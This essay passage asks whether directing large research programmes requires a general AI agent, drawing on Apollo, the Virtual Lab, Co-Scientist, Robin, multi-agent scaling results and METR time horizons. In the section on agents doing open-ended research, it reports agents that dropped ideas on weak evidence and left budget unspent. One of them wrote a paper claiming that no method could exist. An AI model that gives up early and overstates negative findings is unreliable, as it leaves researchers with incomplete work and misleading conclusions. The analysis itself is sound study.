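People did the integrating in Apollo and extreme ultraviolet lithography, so these programmes show that an AI need not hold the integrator's role, at least in projects of that kind. But those people were general agents, so the programmes are not evidence that the role can be filled without agency. If anything, they suggest that it requires a lot of agency. Houbolt kept going after repeated refusals, and Intel took over the funding when the government withdrew, so both wanted the outcome in Soares's behaviourist sense.

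The histories do support Drexler's idea that different parties can supply the parts of agency. Kennedy set Apollo's goal, Langley found the plan, Shea compared it with the others, and the contractors built the hardware. In the chip industry, each company pursued its own goals with great determination, but nobody had a plan for the whole industry. An AI service could take over some of these jobs, such as estimating the lander's weight, without taking over the rest.

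People might not be able to keep up with much faster designers. The ten-year calculation allowed two years for human decisions, and NASA took more than a year to make a single choice. The change board considered about 19 proposals at each meeting, which left about 25 minutes for each if a meeting lasted eight hours. If AI services sent the board ten times as many, it would have two and a half minutes for each. Ten boards working in parallel would restore the time, but somebody would then have to check for conflicts between the decisions of 45 pairs of boards.

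The designs might also be harder to understand. During Apollo 10, the temperature of a fuel cell began to swing up and down. Engineers at NASA and two contractors analysed the system, ran a full test and explained the swings within weeks, in time to give the next crew a procedure for stopping them. They could do this because people had designed the fuel cell and knew how it was meant to work. If an AI had designed a molecular motor by searching through millions of shapes, engineers might have to rely on testing alone. A programme could ask its design services for simpler parts with fewer connections, as Low did with his 100 wires, and accept that this would rule out some of the best designs.

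## What AI research systems built on specialised tools show

Several recent research systems use narrow tools for technical design but give part of the integrator's job to a general language model. Ngo predicted a similar arrangement, in which a broadly informed AI oversees specialised modules. How strongly these systems support his prediction depends on which decisions the model made and which people made.

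### The Virtual Lab

James Zou of Stanford University and John Pak of the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a non-profit research centre in San Francisco, wanted proteins that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They gave the problem to the Virtual Lab, a system their team described in *Nature* in July 2025. A language model acting as principal investigator, the head of a laboratory, decided what expertise the project needed. It created agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning, according to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025). Another agent looked for faults in the others' ideas.

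The agents' most important decision was to work with nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, instead of whole antibodies. They reasoned that software can model a smaller protein with more confidence. This counts as choosing a subgoal, since all the later work depended on it. But Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* describes the original question as designing "antibodies or Nanobodies", so the agents may have been choosing between two options they were given.

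Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a journal editorial, describe the design procedure that the agents then set up:

1. The agents started from four known nanobodies and considered mutations to them.
2. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, estimated how plausible each mutation was.
3. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the promising candidates would fit against the virus's spike protein.
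4. Rosetta, a program that calculates molecular energies, refined the structures and estimated how strongly they would bind.
5. A weighted score combined these results and ranked the candidates.

Narrow tools therefore did the molecular design. The general model chose the tools, put them in order and decided how to combine their results.

Pak's laboratory tested 92 of the designs. Bacteria produced more than 90 per cent of them as soluble proteins. Two gained the ability to bind to recent variants, one to JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1. According to the editorial, researchers still had to find out whether the nanobodies stop infection and are safe.

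Biohub reports that human words made up about 1 per cent of the conversations, but that figure doesn't measure how much the researchers decided. If the meetings ran to 100,000 words, 1,000 words would be plenty to set the goal and rule out any design that was too expensive to test. The researchers also supplied the tools that the agents asked for, and they could read every transcript and redirect the project.

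The planner's broad knowledge may not have mattered much either. Its reason for preferring nanobodies concerned only molecules and software, so a domain-restricted AI might have reached the same conclusion. Knowledge of public health was needed to decide that new variants were worth working on, but people had made that decision before the agents started.

### Nanobody design without a general planner

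Other researchers have arranged similar tools themselves. In *Design of nanobody targeting SARS-CoV-2 spike glycoprotein using CDR-grafting*, Ferraz, Adan and colleagues (2025) used molecular simulation and machine learning to design a nanobody against the same spike protein. *NanoDeNovo* describes a semi-automated series of programs for designing nanobodies against a strain of poliovirus. Its developers published the full series for others to use. The review *Nanobodies in biomedicine* lists 14 programs for designing binding proteins. Researchers have applied eight of them to new nanobodies with a relatively high success rate.

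In a pipeline of this kind, people choose the target, the starting proteins, the order of the programs and the score a design must reach. A script can then pass each program's output to the next. A script could also have run the Virtual Lab's procedure once somebody had devised it.

The general planner was therefore a convenience for this job. Biohub's reason for wanting one is also convenience, as a molecular biologist may not have the money or contacts to bring together a virologist, an immunologist and a data specialist. A fixed pipeline is less useful when a whole approach fails. If no nanobody bound to the virus, the pipeline would keep producing more nanobodies until a person stopped it.

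The Virtual Lab also partly supports Drexler's view that general work benefits from specialised roles. According to the editorial, teams of agents without defined specialities repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a useful strategy. But general language models filled all the specialist roles, as Drexler's open agency model allows, so the benefit came from dividing the work rather than limiting what each agent knew.

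### Systems that propose experiments

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that produces hypotheses and plans for testing them. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, and a supervising agent divides the work among other agents, which propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in debates and revise them. The system scores the hypotheses with Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players, and returns a ranked list. Co-Scientist is built from agents, but a scientist who receives the list and decides what to do with it is using a tool AI.

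In their main test, Gottweis and colleagues had the system search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they showed oncologists the 30 highest-ranked proposals. The oncologists chose five drugs for laboratory testing, and three of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. This is a good result, but it reflects the oncologists' choices as well as the system's ranking.

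The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in early laboratory work, and gave the system no expert advice while it searched. Experts picked three drugs from the new list, and one of them, KIRA6, was active. In one type of leukaemia cell, a concentration of 10 nanomolar produced half the maximum effect, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic comparison cells. But two of the other three leukaemia cell types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the comparison cells more readily than those two types.

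In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it, so the system could not simply look it up. Within two days, it ranked the same explanation first, which is impressive. But the researchers knew that the question was worth asking and had an answer, and the director of a molecular programme would often know neither.

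A small comparison with other AI models was less striking. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also uses experimental results to revise its hypotheses. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the scientific literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied it to dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells behind the retina clear away debris, and proposed the drug ripasudil for this purpose. People did the laboratory work. Ghareeb and Chang say that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text of their paper, although they call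 the whole approach "semi-autonomous".

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a test-ready hypothesis for a broader discovery. This mistake is easy to make. In their summary, for example, Ghareeb and Chang call ripasudil both a "novel treatment" and a "therapeutic candidate". The second description is safer until trials show that the drug helps patients with this disease.

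Both researchers also worked on Kosmos, which is presented in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) as a system for autonomous discovery. "Autonomous" can be misleading here. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) observes that human experts still oversee Co-Scientist, Robin and similar teams of agents. In the Virtual Lab and Robin, people asked the question and carried out the laboratory work, and the agents worked autonomously between those steps.

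Language models also direct work on materials. *Model Discovery Agent* groups SciAgents, a materials design system, with the Virtual Lab because in both a language model proposes and judges ideas. *Model Discovery Agent* itself combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, a statistical method for choosing the experiments that should be most informative. Part of the decision about what to do next can therefore be calculated, at least when somebody can write down the competing explanations.

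### When a coordinator helps

If a programme uses general models, it still has to decide whether one agent should do everything or a coordinator should divide the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and a matching computing budget. The table shows how teams performed relative to a single agent.

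| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a central coordinator | Change with agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70% |

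The difference between finance and Minecraft comes mainly from how well the task divides. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A coordinator split the same job among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary work. The messages between the agents used up computation needed for the task.

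A molecular programme would contain both kinds of work. Four agents could each study a different possible coating for the building block at the same time. Finding out why the blocks clump is more like the Minecraft task, because each test depends on the result of the last. This gives some support to Ngo's argument that dividing a task can make the work worse, but also to Simon's point that the outcome depends on how strongly the parts affect one another.

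A coordinator can catch other agents' mistakes. In an analysis of agents' logs, coordination failures caused 17.2 times as much extra work as the single-agent baseline when agents worked separately, and 4.4 times as much when they had a coordinator. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. A formula they built from their results picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. The newest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

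Coordinating larger teams also takes more computation. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing applications used the least computation per agent in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total and per-agent computation rose.

None of this work tested whether the coordinator has to be a general model. General models filled every role, and the comparison did not include a human coordinator or a fixed script.

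### Agents that would not start again

Directing research involves more than finishing set tasks. AI companies report that their models already help to develop new models, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that most tests of such work use a fixed score. For a more open test, they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had them write their own papers. The original researchers then marked the agents' papers, acting as conference reviewers.

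One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for experiments. It could search the web and create other agents to help.

The agents did the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers more readable, but did not help with the experiments. The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

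The main problem was deciding what to do when an idea failed. The agent looking for unusual data tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, often on weak evidence. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of resuming the search for a working method, it wrote a paper arguing that none could exist. The other agent had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours.

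Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its drafts. The reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, wrote that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

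In the molecular programme, this would be like a director responding to the year-three failure by proving ever more carefully that the charged blocks clump. The agents had broad knowledge, could act for days and chose their own subgoals, so those abilities are not enough for good integration. The experiment cannot show whether those abilities are necessary, because the people who had worked on the same questions for months also had them.

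Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. This agent failed in similar ways, although it used real data that the first agent had mostly neglected. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days.

These results support limited conclusions. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human control. The team plans to test newer models. Predictions that agents will fail can also be wrong. Of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand, 9 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

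### From sixteen hours to several years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The true figure could be considerably higher, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The newest systems may not appear, because METR updates its results irregularly and skips some models.

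If the horizon doubled seven times from 16 hours, it would reach 2,048 hours, about one working year. At four months per doubling, this would take 28 months, or until about mid-2028 counting from early 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, at which seven doublings would take 30 months. Its earlier estimate, from an older set of tasks, was 165 days, at which they would take 38 months.

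These dates depend on the trend continuing and on a starting point that METR can barely measure. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its analysis had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size in the starting point is roughly a third of a doubling, so it would change the date by only about six weeks. A change in the doubling time matters much more because it applies to all seven doublings.

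If a researcher spent three months on one of the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, that would be roughly 500 hours of work, or five doublings beyond a 16-hour horizon. An AI with that horizon would probably fail, so its failure would be weak evidence that AI can never learn to direct research. But lack of time does not explain why agents stopped looking for better ideas with most of their budget left.

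An AI with a time horizon of a working year could not necessarily direct a molecular programme for a year, because the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI keeps working. The AI might finish a year-long task in an afternoon. METR's tasks also come with a goal and a test of success, but in a programme the integrator often has to supply both.

Reliability also matters more when tasks take longer. Suppose a programme consisted of ten year-long tasks in a row, and an AI had a 50 per cent chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all ten without a failure would be less than one in a thousand. If people could recognise each failure and have the AI try again, it would need 20 attempts on average to finish the programme. That may be practical when each attempt takes an afternoon of computing, but not when it takes a year in the laboratory.

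### Choosing a general planner and needing one

The Virtual Lab, Co-Scientist and Robin show that builders who want AI to direct scientific tools choose general language models, but not that they have to. A language model is ready to use, accepts goals in plain English and has learned something about almost every tool it might need. Developers also lack the finished programmes they would need to train a specialised planner, so they have reason to choose a general model even if a narrower one could do the job.

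The builders' choice to use general models is still some evidence for Ngo. If integration needed little knowledge beyond the tools themselves, they might have preferred something simpler and cheaper. But in all three systems people set the goal and did the laboratory work, and with Co-Scientist, experts also chose which drugs to test. The successes therefore came from people, general models and narrow tools together.

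A fairer test would give the same tools and budget to a general model, a team of scientists and a fixed script, and count how many working molecules each produced. The test would have to be large, because only about 2 per cent of the Virtual Lab's designs gained binding to new variants. Researchers would need to test about 1,100 designs from each integrator to tell reliably whether another had doubled this rate to 4 per cent.

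For atomically precise manufacturing, a direct test of integration would be more useful. Researchers could give integrators pairs of components that work alone but fail together, as the charged blocks and the DNA frame did, without explaining why they fail. They could measure how long each integrator took to find the cause, how many experiments it used and whether it would abandon a component that had taken months to make.
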